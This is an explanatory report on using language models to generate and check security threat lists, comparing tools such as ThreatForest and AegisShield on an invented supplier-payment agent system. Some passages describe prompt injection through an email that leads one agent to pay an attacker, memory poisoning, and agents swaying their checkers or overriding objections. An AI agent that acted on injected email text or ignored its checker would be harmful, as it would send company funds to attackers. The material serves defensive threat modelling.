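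If two models report the same common threat and a third reports an unusual one, a model merging their lists for consistency may drop the unusual threat. A team using this method should therefore keep the separate lists.

### ThreatForest: from code to attack trees

ThreatForest, which Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services presented in July 2026, has the most detailed published pipeline of this kind. Its scanner summarises the services, logins and data flows it finds in the code and in the files that define the cloud servers.

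A threat agent turns the summary into statements with a fixed form: the attacker, their access or knowledge, what they can do, what this leads to and the consequence. In the supplier system, a statement might say that an outsider who can email the supplier mailbox can request a change of bank details, which puts a false account number in the record and results in payments to the outsider. The fixed form makes it harder for the model to write only "data could be compromised".

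Other agents then build attack trees for the threats in parallel. In one of the tested applications, a chatbot, the attacker's goal was to steal personal data from stored conversations. The tree started with an insider who had access to the database. The insider then found the right table, read it, extracted the personal data and sent it elsewhere.

Working in parallel saves time, but the agents can't share their findings. If a stolen account allows both data theft and greater access to the system, ThreatForest analyses it twice. It also doesn't produce exactly one tree per threat. It produced nine trees for the chatbot's twelve threats, and 100 trees for the 84 threats across all seven tested applications.

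For each step in a tree, ThreatForest looks for a matching technique in a catalogue such as ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' methods from the non-profit MITRE. A small language model converts the step and each technique description into lists of 768 numbers. The program then compares the step's list, a, with each technique's list, b, by calculating their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which tends to be higher when the texts have similar meanings. It picks the technique with the highest score if that score is at least 0.3. A final agent suggests mitigations for the matched techniques.

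#### Rule-based checks and human review

After each main stage, ordinary code checks the output for requirements such as whether a threat has all the required fields and refers to components in the scanner's summary, and whether each branch of a tree has a valid parent. If the output fails, the responsible agent tries again, up to a fixed limit. These checks take little computation and give the same result every time, but Leo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't catch a well-formed statement that is wrong.

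People review the work at three points. They first correct the scanner's summary. An interviewer agent then asks them about the application, starting with its stage of deployment, and adds the answers. Finally, they review the threats, considering whether each makes sense, whether its priority is right, whether it is a false positive and whether anything is missing. They can remove or reorder threats directly, or write comments asking the threat agent for revisions. This last review happens before the system builds the trees, so reviewers don't have to read detailed trees for threats that don't exist.

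#### Why every application had twelve threats

Leo and colleagues ran ThreatForest on seven sample applications, including a car manufacturing system, a healthcare analytics service and a travel booking site. It generated exactly twelve threats for each. The applications can't have been equally complex, since the number of attack steps ranged from 116 to 333.

The tool probably listed twelve threats for each of the seven applications because twelve is the top of its preset range. According to AWS's *Workflow Phases*, part of the tool's documentation, the threat agent generates 8 to 12 threats when the project has no existing threat file. The count therefore doesn't show how many threats there were, and a thirteenth could have been just as serious.

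Asking for a fixed number of threats can also make a model pad a short list. It is better to ask for every threat the model can support from the description, then repeat the request until no new threats appear.

According to the documentation, if the project already contains a threat file, the agent uses that file instead of generating its own list. A team that leaves an old threat model in the folder may therefore get detailed attack trees for its old threats but no new threats.

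#### Scores from a panel of models

Three models scored the results. One was told to be critical, another penalised anything that didn't fit the application's technology, and the third looked for omissions and invented details. They used five grades, from unacceptable (0) through acceptable (0.5) to excellent (1). For technique mapping, they only decided whether each match was defensible. A fourth model could confirm the median grade, or lower it if it named a specific defect.

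Threat statements averaged 0.63, attack trees 0.64 and mitigations 0.68, all between "acceptable" and "good". The threat statements scored 0.72 for relevance and 0.59 for technical accuracy. The most common defect was a reference to technology that was not in the scanner's summary. The rule-based checks should prevent this kind of error, but they may check only the field that lists affected components, and the model can still mention others in the text.

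Technique mapping scored 0.29. Nearly every step received a technique, but fewer than a third of the matches were defensible. In the chatbot tree, the insider's existing access to the database was matched to a technique for running code in the cloud, although the insider hadn't run anything at that point. A stricter similarity threshold would leave more steps unmatched without correcting the remaining matches.

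Leo and colleagues planned for human experts to confirm the grades, but the published scores come from a panel of models grading a model's work. They had a model from another family regrade a sample. Its grades were within one grade of the panel's in 97.6% of the graded judgements, but they matched exactly only about half the time and were more favourable overall. The scores are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how many threats an expert would accept.

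#### The pipeline against a single call

The same panel also scored a much simpler method, in which Leo and colleagues gave one agent the same model, code-reading tools and output format, and told it to produce everything in a single structured answer.

| Average over the applications | ThreatForest | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique mapping | 0.29 | 0.63 |
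| Mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques per application | 89 | about 29 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Running time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The single call produced better threat statements and mitigations for about a sixth of the price. It also more than doubled the mapping score, because the main model named the techniques itself instead of leaving them to a similarity search. This comparison supports Leo and colleagues' conclusion that the search is the weak component. The panel used the same model family that chose the techniques, so shared blind spots may have helped the single call somewhat.

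ThreatForest had better coverage, producing almost three times as many attack steps as the single call. The depth of its trees also varied less between applications, with averages of 4.6 to 5.5 levels, compared with 2.0 to 6.6 for the single call. This consistency is useful to an organisation that reviews many applications.

But the counts exaggerate the gain, because many of ThreatForest's technique matches are wrong. If 29% of 240 matches are defensible, an application gets about 70 defensible matches, compared with about 55 from the single call, assuming the call matched every step. The coverage figures also count steps and techniques, so they don't show that the pipeline found more separate threats.

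Both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken. A single call to a stronger model might well produce a longer and more even list, which would weaken the case for the pipeline. The review points would still be useful, and a team can add them to a much simpler process.

### Four candidates for the supplier system

The following candidates are invented, but each is typical of what these methods can produce for the supplier-payment system.

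| | Candidate threat |
|---|---|
| (a) | An outsider puts hostile text in an email to the supplier mailbox. Agent A passes on a change of bank details, B enters it in the shared record, and C trusts the record and pays the outsider. |
| (b) | An attacker poisons the agents' shared memory, causing other agents to act on false information. |
| (c) | An attacker steals the credential for the vector database and alters the documents that the agents retrieve. |
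| (d) | A dishonest supplier splits a false €12,000 claim into three invoices of €4,000, so that C pays them without the finance officer's approval. |

Candidate (a) follows an attack through the whole system. Either an open request or a request to trace every route from the mailbox to the bank could produce it. Requests about single boundaries might return only pieces of it, such as a forged email at TB1 or an unchecked account number at TB3.

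Candidate (b) describes the same threat in the terms of a taxonomy. The shared memory is the supplier record, and the false information is the account number. Going through OWASP's list would easily produce this version, since memory poisoning is its first entry. A program that compares wording might not detect the duplication, because the two descriptions share few words.

A vector database stores text so that a program can search it by meaning. Many agent systems have one, and MAESTRO mentions such stores in its data layer, but the supplier system has none. A model could easily write threat (c) from its general knowledge of agents. A rule-based check would reject the threat if the model listed the database as an affected component, but could pass it if the model listed "shared record" and mentioned the database only in the text.

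Candidate (d) depends on the approval limit. Nobody has to steal a login, alter a message or deceive an agent about its instructions, and C handles every invoice as designed, so a checklist of technical attacks may miss it. Someone who investigates payment fraud would look for it immediately. In the manner of Auspex, a team could put that habit into a prompt that asks how someone could stay below each limit in the system.

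The prompt can make all four easier to check by requiring the model to quote the part of the description that supports each threat and to name the boundaries the threat crosses. The model would have nothing to quote for (c). For (a) and (b), it should point to the same record and the same agents, which would reveal the overlap. If the team merges them, it should keep the wording of (a), because (b) doesn't mention the email that starts the attack or the payment that completes it.

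## How accurate and complete generated threat lists are

A generated list can include threats that aren't real and leave out threats that are. Researchers measure the first failure with precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and the second with recall, the share of real threats that are listed. In the supplier-payment system, candidate (c) lowers precision because it describes an attack on a vector database that the company doesn't have. Recall would be lower if the model had missed candidate (d), the false claim split into three small invoices.

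Nobody has a complete list of the real threats to a system, so most researchers compare the model's list with one from experts. They count a generated threat as correct if it matches one on the experts' list. Mistakes and omissions in the experts' list therefore make the scores less accurate.

### How an incomplete reference list distorts the scores

Suppose experts list 30 threats to a system and a model lists 50, of which 18 match the experts' threats. Precision is 18/50, or 0.36, and recall is 18/30, or 0.60. Almost two thirds of the model's entries don't match any threat on the experts' list.

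But an unmatched entry could also be a real threat that the experts missed. The experts review the 32 unmatched entries, accept 10 as valid and reject 22. This brings the model's total to 28 valid threats and the number of known threats to 40.

| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats | 30 | 40 |
| Valid threats on the model's list | 18 | 28 |
| Model's precision | 18/50 = 0.36 | 28/50 = 0.56 |
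| Model's recall | 18/30 = 0.60 | 28/40 = 0.70 |
| Experts' recall | 30/30 = 1.00 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The model's list is the same in both columns. Before the review, the model's recall was 40 points lower than the experts', which was perfect by definition. After the review, the model's recall was five points lower.

Gaps in the reference list always lower measured precision, because real threats missing from the list are counted as errors. They can raise or lower measured recall. Here the review raised the model's recall because all ten threats it added came from the model's own list. Nobody searched for threats that both the model and the experts had missed. If there are ten such threats, the model's true recall is 28/50, or 0.56, and the experts' is 0.60. The model's recall is therefore at most 0.70 if the experts judged every entry correctly, but they may have misjudged some. *Usefulness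 of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports a small pilot in which people with access to a model's advice accepted more false threats.

The example also assumes that every entry is a separate threat. If two of the ten additions only reworded two others, the model would have found 26 of 38 known threats, a recall of 0.68. Broad wording causes the opposite problem, since a single entry such as "An attacker compromises an agent" could match half of the experts' list while giving them almost no information.

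### Comparisons with expert lists

The reference list in the example is about the usual size. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, or about 31 per system. It tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on STRIDE threats, using either one agent or two working together. The models produced some plausible threats missing from the reference lists, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' threat models. The abstract, from the ICTSS software testing conference, doesn't report precision, recall, or whether one agent or two did better. The study therefore supports the general pattern in the example but not any particular numbers.

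The blog post *threat modeling with llms* gives numbers, but only for one application, a sample newsletter program that uses generative AI. The developers of a new pipeline compared its output with a reference threat model, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their pipeline, the model describes attackers, entry points and assets, and a person verifies the descriptions. The pipeline then searches for chains of threats across several components.

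| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Generated context with questions and answers | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Generated context only | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| STRIDE GPT | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The full pipeline found twice as many of the reference threats as the version with the best precision, but more than half of its entries matched none of them. That's usually acceptable in a first draft, since an expert checking the list can delete false entries but can't see which threats are missing. The figures are rough, however. All the recall values are close to multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the reference list had only seven threats. If so, finding one more or one fewer would change recall by 14 percentage points.

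Both of these comparisons depend on deciding when two threats match. Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, used a language model for most of this matching. The test covered one application from a Portuguese engineering institute, and Batista prepared the reference threat model by hand. Several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, generated threats through STRIDE GPT with four different prompts. Another model then scored the output from 1 to 5 for overall consistency, plausibility, and coverage of the targets, weaknesses and attack methods in the reference.

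Separate marks are useful because two threats can have the same target but involve different attacks. No combination of model and prompt came close to the reference in every STRIDE category. The reference is a narrow standard, though, because it is one person's analysis of one application, and any threat that Batista overlooked would have counted against a model that listed it.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with a broader human standard, four reference lists that represented the work of both novices and experts. The two applications involved biometric authentication (logging in with a physical feature such as a face). The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and worst on expert-level threats. This weakness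 matters more than the average score because a team that uses a model to make up for a lack of expertise needs the expert-level threats. Differences between tools depended about as much on the prompts as on the underlying model's reasoning ability.

#### What a similarity score can show

Mollaeefar and colleagues had software match the threats, and so did Grofsky (2025) in a larger test of AegisShield, a tool that uses GPT-4o and public feeds of known vulnerabilities to write STRIDE threats. Grofsky took 243 expert threats from 15 published case studies and ran AegisShield 30 times on each case. Each run produced 18 threats, three for each STRIDE type, for a total of 8,100.

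Grofsky used cosine similarity to compare generated threats with expert threats of the same STRIDE type. A run counted as a success if at least one of its 18 threats scored 0.7 or more against an expert threat. Of the 450 runs, 397 (88%) succeeded. In 14 of the 15 cases, the share of successful runs was significantly above half.

A run needed only one match to succeed, even if it also listed 17 false threats. In the largest case, which had 32 expert threats, a run could succeed while missing 31 of them. The success rate therefore measures neither precision nor recall.

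Grofsky also reports an average similarity of 0.51 over all 21,870 pairs, of which 7% reached the threshold. These figures may understate the quality of the generated threats. Even a perfect list would have a low average, because most of its threats would differ from any given expert threat.

The threshold can also misclassify individual pairs. "An outsider poses as agent B to deceive agent C" and "an outsider poses as agent C to deceive agent B" would probably score very high, although they are different attacks. Candidates (a) and (b) from the supplier system, which describe the same attack in different words, might score low. If AegisShield filed a correct threat under a different STRIDE type than the expert did, the test never compared the two.

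The scores also depend on the language model that converts the threats into numbers. Grofsky tried two alternatives. One missed obvious matches, and the other gave high scores to threats that had little in common. A score of 0.7 can therefore mean different things with different models. At best, a high score shows that two descriptions are about similar things, so an expert still has to decide whether the threat could happen in the system.

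#### Coarse labels make a list look complete

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) compared labels instead of descriptions. Its dataset pairs 100 Amazon cloud systems with expert threat models and took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. The study measured how many of the labels in the expert threat models also appeared in threat models generated by six language models.

With three examples in the prompt and a diagram written as code, GPT-4.1 recovered 98.7% of the STRIDE types, 90.0% of the categories in OWASP's Top 10 and 49.9% of the ATT&CK techniques. STRIDE has only six types, so almost any varied list will include most of them, and the 98.7% doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 found nearly every threat. ATT&CK has far more entries, so its score better indicates whether the model identified the same attacks as the experts. That score is still indirect, because a model can describe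 an attack correctly but label it with the wrong technique.

### A test against known flaws

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) avoids the expert list by using two applications whose developers had built in security flaws for training. In the test, AzureGoat, a cloud application, has seven known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application, has 63.

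Adamov and colleagues gave the architecture diagrams, data flow diagrams and descriptions to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which ran on GPT-5. They changed the applications' names in case the applications appeared in GPT-5's training data, and used the lists of flaws only for scoring. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable. They also ran Microsoft's rule-based threat modelling tool on the same systems for comparison.

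| Application | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, least documentation | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, best single configuration | 54 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, two configurations merged | 58 of 63 | 35 of 63 |

ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's tool differed most on the flaws in VulnBank's AI customer support. ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten, and Microsoft's tool covered none. More documentation generally increased coverage, but one further addition reduced it from 54 flaws to 52.

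This is good evidence that a model can find real weaknesses from a design, because the flaws definitely existed. But the score doesn't measure precision. Adamov and colleagues counted threats that fitted a framework such as STRIDE as valid even if they matched no known flaw, so a tool could raise its score just by listing more. The flaws may also be easier to find than a company's real ones. The developers chose them to teach common mistakes, whereas the supplier system's approval limit is a weakness only because of how that company pays its bills.

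### Kinds of error

Two lists with the same precision can need very different amounts of repair. The examples below are invented and refer to the supplier-payment system.

| Kind of error | How it could show |
|---|---|
| Invented component | An attacker steals the login to a vector database that doesn't exist |
| Duplicate in new words | The list has separate entries for poisoned shared memory and a false account number in the supplier record |
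| Generic threat | "Weak authentication could allow unauthorised access", with no agent, route or consequence |
| Wrong scope | Burglars break into the bank's data centre |
| Inflated severity | The model rates an unreadable email as critical, although it simply waits for the finance team |
| Wrong category | A forged sender address appears only under denial of service |
| Missing local fact | No threat mentions payments just below €5,000 |
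| Unstable list | One run includes agent C's outdated copy of the record, and the next run doesn't |

Few researchers have counted these errors separately. The 35% false-positive figure for Auspex, for example, combines several causes. Grofsky counted an error related to the outside technology in Leo and colleagues' threat statements, finding that AegisShield made up identifiers for ATT&CK techniques in 93 of 8,100 threats, or about 1%. A program can find a false identifier by looking it up, but recognising an invented component requires an accurate description of the system.

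Duplicate threats are hard to count because they can be worded differently. Grofsky found only 71 threats that appeared word for word in more than one run. But AegisShield generated 540 threats for each system, while the experts had listed 10 to 32. It's very unlikely that each system had 540 different threats, so most of the entries must have repeated others in different words.

#### Threats that are true but useless

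A generic threat can count as correct in every test described so far. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues therefore argue that a useful description should identify the design flaw and propose a fix, explain why the threat matters, and be specific to the system.

Verreydt and colleagues illustrate what makes a threat description useful with two examples from a system with facial recognition, which stores each face as a list of numbers called a feature vector. ChatGPT listed the threat that malware or an attacker could extract the stored vectors, and recommended encrypting them in a protected part of the device. STRIDE GPT's output described how someone could use stolen vectors to identify the user or to train a model to imitate the user's face.

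Other entries only repeated common security advice. ChatGPT listed repeated guessing of feature vectors and suggested limiting the number of attempts, much as one would for passwords. STRIDE GPT listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, though it is a safeguard.

AegisShield's threats were short, with a median of 13 words compared with 21 for the experts' threats, which left little room for detail. More detailed case studies made almost no difference to how closely the tool's threats matched the experts'. Grofsky attributes this to the case studies containing few technical specifics, which led the tool to write general threats. This fits the earlier advice to describe permissions, memory and approval limits before asking for threats.

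Batista tried to prevent generic entries by prompting the models with examples of generic threats to avoid. Combining these examples with instructions to reason step by step worked best in most STRIDE categories. The examples are easy to add to any of the prompting methods, but the evidence comes from one application.

#### Wrong labels and unusable answers

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, studied the wrong-category error on its own. They gave eight small open models from the Llama family six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE types applied to each. Four of the models had extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity. Different prompts and settings produced 52 configurations.

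Each configuration's score was its F1 multiplied by the share of its answers that were usable. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. The best configuration, a general-purpose model with examples in its prompt, scored 68.75%. It chose 18 labels, including 11 of the 14 correct ones. The security-trained model scored 64.71% at best, so its extra training brought no clear advantage.

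A program that always answered with all six types would have a recall of 1, a precision of 14/36 and an F1 of 56%. Only eight of the 52 configurations had a higher F1.

Many answers couldn't be scored. In the worst configuration, 70% were unusable because they were empty, contained only computer code, used labels outside STRIDE or had similar faults. Some answers were contradictory, for example explaining a threat as spoofing but labelling it tampering. One configuration had an F1 of 75% on its usable answers, but it had given usable answers for only two of the six threats, so the penalty cut its score to 25%. None of the models answered that it couldn't decide.

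Current large models probably give far fewer empty or malformed answers. It is still worth checking for contradictions between an explanation and its label, because a team may use the labels to decide who handles a threat. The test had only six threats, so small differences between models mean little.

#### Errors that nobody has measured well

None of these tests measured how often the AI lists out-of-scope threats or overstates a threat's severity. Adamov and colleagues' method would even count an out-of-scope threat as valid if it fitted the framework. AegisShield scores each threat's severity, but Grofsky left those scores out of the analysis.

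The effect of missing facts about the organisation shows up only indirectly, in the tools' weak results on expert-level threats. Measuring it directly would require a reference list that marks which threats depend on such facts. The team could then check whether the description given to the model included the facts behind each threat it missed. A better description would help only where those facts were missing.

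A model's output can change when the same request is repeated. In 30 runs on one of Grofsky's cases, an energy system with connected devices, 19 produced a close match to an expert threat and 11 didn't. Pourhanifeh and colleagues asked for each label ten times and found that the smaller models' answers often changed.

Because of this variation, a merged list can cover more real threats than any single list. In the VulnBank test, ThreMoLIA covered 54 flaws with one set of documents and 52 with a larger set, but 58 when Adamov and colleagues merged the results. If merging simply pooled the two lists, 48 flaws appeared on both and ten on only one. However, a merged list also includes the false threats from every run. If false threats vary more between runs than real ones do, precision will fall as the team adds runs.

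### Older models, and no multi-agent systems

All the models named in these studies, including the studies from 2026, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them. The most recent is GPT-5, in Adamov and colleagues' test. The others include GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the label test used small models that were already far behind the best ones. Current models would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, such as inventing components, but none of these studies shows how many fewer.

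None of them measures the precision or recall of a generated threat list for a multi-agent system either. The closest are the tests on VulnBank's AI customer support and on the newsletter application. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* examines a business system in which several language model agents process customers' emails and write market reports, but the researchers did the threat modelling themselves instead of asking a model for a list.

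Existing scores may not apply to multi-agent systems. A model can do well on a banking application by recognising common flaws in single components. In the supplier system, it would also have to identify that agent C can pay a false account even when every agent stays within its permissions. Expert lists for such systems are also likely to have more gaps, because few people have much experience of attacks on them. Comparing the model's list with an expert list would then understate the model's precision even more than in the example with 30 and 50 threats, and its recall would be harder to interpret.

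### What generated lists add

Experts' lists are a demanding but imperfect standard. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* cites an earlier evaluation of STRIDE that found the method slow and analysts prone to missing threats. Adamov and colleagues add that experts disagree and work at different levels of detail. A model that finds valid threats missing from the experts' list, as in Zelenskiy and Sadovykh's study, is useful even if its own list is worse overall.

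Generated threats can also be more specific than those from older software. Verreydt and colleagues contrast a traditional tool's output, "User can be spoofed", with a generated threat in which an attacker gets past facial recognition by holding up a good photograph or video of the user. With the generated version, the team knows what to test. The VulnBank results suggest that models also cover a wider range of threats, at least compared with a tool whose rules don't cover AI.

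Speed is the clearest benefit, but experts still have to read the draft. In the example, they would read 50 entries to find ten threats they had missed. At five minutes per entry, this would take one expert a little over four hours. That would be worth the time if one of the ten were the split invoices, but not if all ten were minor variations on threats that the company's existing controls already prevent.

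## How experts check the list and find what is missing

Experts reviewing a generated list should divide their time between two separate tasks. The first is to check whether each threat is real for this system, correctly described and in scope. The second is to look for threats that the list leaves out.

### Choosing the reviewers

A review needs someone who knows this system, someone who knows how people attack agents, and someone who knows what a failure would cost the business. For the supplier-payment system, the reviewers could be the engineer who maintains the three agents, a security specialist who has tested agents elsewhere, and the finance officer who approves the large payments.

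One person seldom knows all of this, because people learn it in different jobs. The engineer knows that the company has no vector database, but may never have seen an agent hijacked through an email. The security specialist has seen that many times, but doesn't know whether the company pays a supplier's invoices one by one or in a single transfer. The finance officer knows how suppliers cheat, but doesn't know which agent can change the record.

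Knowing a system well isn't enough to find all the threats to it. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, members of a development team read about the threats that researchers had found in the team's product. One team member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of data leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own."

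Long experience does not guarantee that an expert will check the list well either. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes earlier experiments on how analysts find safety hazards. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. That is only one case, but it is a reason not to fill the panel with the most senior people available.

Differences between the reviewers can also reveal threats. Shostack (2014), in *Experimental Approaches*, suggests bringing teams together to discuss the design of their software and investigating whatever they argue about. If two teams have different ideas of how the software works, an attacker may be able to exploit the mismatch. In the supplier system, the teams that built agents A and B might each believe that the other team's agent confirms each change of bank details with the supplier, and so consider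 their own part safe.

A small company may not have three suitable people, so one person can take two of the roles. If nobody can fill a role, the team should write that down and treat the questions that depend on that role as unanswered.

The reviewers need the written description of the system as well as the diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* cites research suggesting that written descriptions of the system and the threats are sometimes more useful than data flow diagrams for judging how complete an analysis is.

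### Six questions for each candidate

The reviewers can put the same questions to every candidate, starting with those that take the least time to answer.

1. Do the parts it names exist? Software can do some of this checking, as in ThreatForest, but the engineer should confirm the answer because the description may be wrong too.
2. Can the actor reach them? The entry should say where the attacker starts. If an outsider needs a database login, getting the login is part of the attack, and the entry has to explain how it happens.
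3. Does each step follow from the one before? At every handoff, the reviewers ask what the receiving agent checks. If one step can't happen and there is no way around it, the threat isn't real.
4. Is it a duplicate? The reviewers compare the starting point, the route and the harm instead of the wording.
5. Is it in scope? Burglars could break into the bank's data centre, but the company can't do anything about the bank's doors.
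6. How bad would it be here? The answer depends on the particular design and business. When two contractors rated the same 35 hazards in Caseley and colleagues' study, they gave 23 of them the same severity, and one reason for the differences was that one contractor's design used more toxic materials.

If the answer to one of the first three questions is "no", the reviewers can usually reject the threat, and the finance officer doesn't have to estimate the cost of an attack that can't happen. But the reviewers should first check whether a small correction would turn the entry into a real threat. For example, an entry that names the wrong agent may still describe a real weakness.

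### Decisions and the reasons for them

Each candidate then gets one of five decisions.

| Decision | When it applies | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every step can happen and the threat is in scope | The facts that support each step, the severity and who judged it |
| Revise | The threat is real, but the entry gets a part, step or category wrong | The original wording, the correction and the reason for it |
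| Merge | Another entry describes the same attack | Which entry remains and any detail it takes over |
| Reject | A part doesn't exist, a step can't happen or the threat is out of scope | The fact that rules it out and what change would reopen it |
| Send for testing | The answer depends on something the reviewers don't know | The open question, who will answer it and by when |

The reviewers accept a low-severity threat if the attack can happen. They give it a low rating so that the company can decide later whether to tolerate the risk.

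Reviewers should record why they reject a threat as carefully as why they accept one. A bare "false positive" won't help someone who wants to know a year later whether a new tool has made the threat possible. The label can also be ambiguous. In the bank's test of Auspex, experts marked sixteen scenarios as both realistic and false positives, and a recorded reason would have shown what they meant. The reasons can also improve the next list. If reviewers reject several entries for mentioning components that don't exist, the team should look for a gap in its description or prompt.

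### Verdicts on the four supplier threats

The reviewers accept candidate (a), the email that leads to a payment into an outsider's account, as a threat. The mailbox, the agents and the supplier record all exist, and anyone can send email to the mailbox. Agent A passes on change requests from any sender, B checks only that the request came from A, and C uses whatever account number it finds in the record.

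The engineer points out that A would pass on an ordinary, polite email request as readily as one containing hostile text, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions wouldn't stop the attack. The finance officer adds that the new account receives no money until the supplier sends its next invoice or the attacker sends a false one, which A would also accept. The reviewers rate the threat as severe because payments of up to €5,000 go out without anyone looking at them, and for larger ones the officer sees the new account number but not the email that requested it.

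Candidate (b), the poisoned shared memory, describes the same attack in general terms, so the reviewers merge it into (a). But (b) doesn't say how the false information gets into the memory, so before closing it, the reviewers check whether there is another way in. The finance team can also instruct B, so someone who stole a finance employee's login could have B change an account number without sending any email. The reviewers add this to the list as a new candidate.

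They reject (c), the attack on the vector database, because the engineer confirms that the system has no vector database, even inside software the company bought. The record includes this reason and a note to reopen the entry if the company ever lets its agents search stored documents.

Candidate (d), the false claim split into three invoices of €4,000, is harder to decide. The finance officer's €5,000 limit applies to payments, not invoices. The officer will see a €12,000 payment if C combines the invoices into one transfer, but nobody will look at them if C pays each one separately. It also matters whether the limit is in ordinary code or only in C's written instructions, which a language model may not follow every time.

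Nobody on the panel knows how C enforces the limit, so the reviewers put (d) on hold. They write the question down, ask the engineer to find out, and set a date. The finance officer notes that the company knows who its suppliers are and could try to recover the money, which would be much harder with the stranger in (a).

### Searching for omissions

The experts have to start looking for missing threats before they see the model's list. Each expert works alone from the confirmed description and writes down every threat they can think of. If they read the model's entries first, they will probably correct and extend those entries instead of thinking of different threats.

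Different questions suit different experts. The engineer can think about shortcuts, temporary fixes and anything that only one colleague understands. The security specialist can ask how far an attacker could get from each outside input. The finance officer can ask how a dishonest employee or supplier would steal from the company.

In the supplier system, the engineer's list includes a threat that only an insider would know about. When the company installed agent B, it gave B the database login of a bookkeeper who has since left. B therefore has all of the bookkeeper's permissions, including the right to add new suppliers. An attacker who deceives B might use this to create a fake supplier instead of changing a real one's account. This would be harder to notice, because no real supplier would be missing a payment and complain. The former bookkeeper may also still know the password.

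The description correctly includes B's database login, but not whose login it was. A model could have listed excessive permissions as a possible threat, but it had no information about the bookkeeper. The team should now update the description, replace the login, and use the model to list the threats again.

Next, the team compares the experts' combined list with the model's. It should ask the same six questions about threats that only the experts listed as it does about the model's, because experts also misremember systems and suggest attacks that can't happen. The team then compares both lists with one or more taxonomies.

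#### Taxonomies have gaps too

In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed extending OWASP's multi-agent guide to cover threat classes they consider missing. One is unsafe delegation escalation, in which an agent gains powers through permissions it inherits. In their example, an agent that should only check work starts carrying out tasks. B's problem is similar, but B got its permissions from a person who left, not from another agent. Even the extended taxonomy would only prompt someone to ask where each agent's permissions came from.

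Some of the other additions are easy to overlook because no single part of the system is obviously at fault. A security filter may remove context from a message, so that the next agent returns the wrong data. An agent may sway the agent that checks its work by using confident language. A planning agent may go ahead with a task despite the checker's objections. The supplier system has no planner or checker, so the last two threats don't apply. The first would apply if the company started filtering emails before A reads them.

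*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026) shows that using several methods doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. The paper checks the threats its three methods found in the company's email-processing system against OWASP's ten categories for language model applications, nine of which applied to the system.

| Category | Methods that found such a threat |
|---|---|
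| Sensitive information disclosure | All three |
| Data and model poisoning | All three |
| Unbounded consumption (overuse of computing resources) | All three |
| Prompt injection | Two |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None |
| Improper output handling | None |
| Excessive agency | None |
| System prompt leakage | None |
| Misinformation | None |

Combining all three methods would cover four categories, the same four that each of the two best methods covered alone. None of the three methods covered excessive agency, which includes giving an agent more permissions than its task requires. B's old login would belong in that category.

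The results come from one system. The researchers left out doubtful matches, so the methods may cover slightly more than the table suggests. But the comparison can't reveal threats that are also missing from OWASP's list.

Methods that work in very different ways may complement each other better than similar ones. *Hybrid Thread Modeling Method* describes a comparison of three methods on two test cases, aircraft maintenance and a swarm of drones. The methods were STRIDE, a brainstorming card game, and one in which analysts imagine people who would misuse the system. None of the three found every threat, so the combined list was longer than any single one. This is a good reason to have the experts write down threats freely before anyone opens a checklist.

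### Estimating how many threats are still missing

After comparing the lists, the team knows how many threats the experts found, how many the model found, and how many both found. In a method called capture-recapture, biologists use the same kind of counts to estimate the size of an animal population. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a project that applies it to security audits by language models.

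Geer (2015) explains the method with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later, they catch 62 frogs, six of which have marks. If marked frogs are as common in the pond as in the second catch, 41/N = 6/62, where N is the number of frogs in the pond. This gives N = 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424.

For threats, the two lists take the place of the two catches. Suppose the experts find 24 valid threats, the model finds 40, and 16 are on both lists. The estimated total is

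N = 24 × 40 / 16 = 60.

The model listed 16 of the experts' 24 threats, or two thirds. If the 40 threats on its list are also two thirds of all the threats, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 24 + 40 − 16 = 48 different threats, so about 12 are missing from both.

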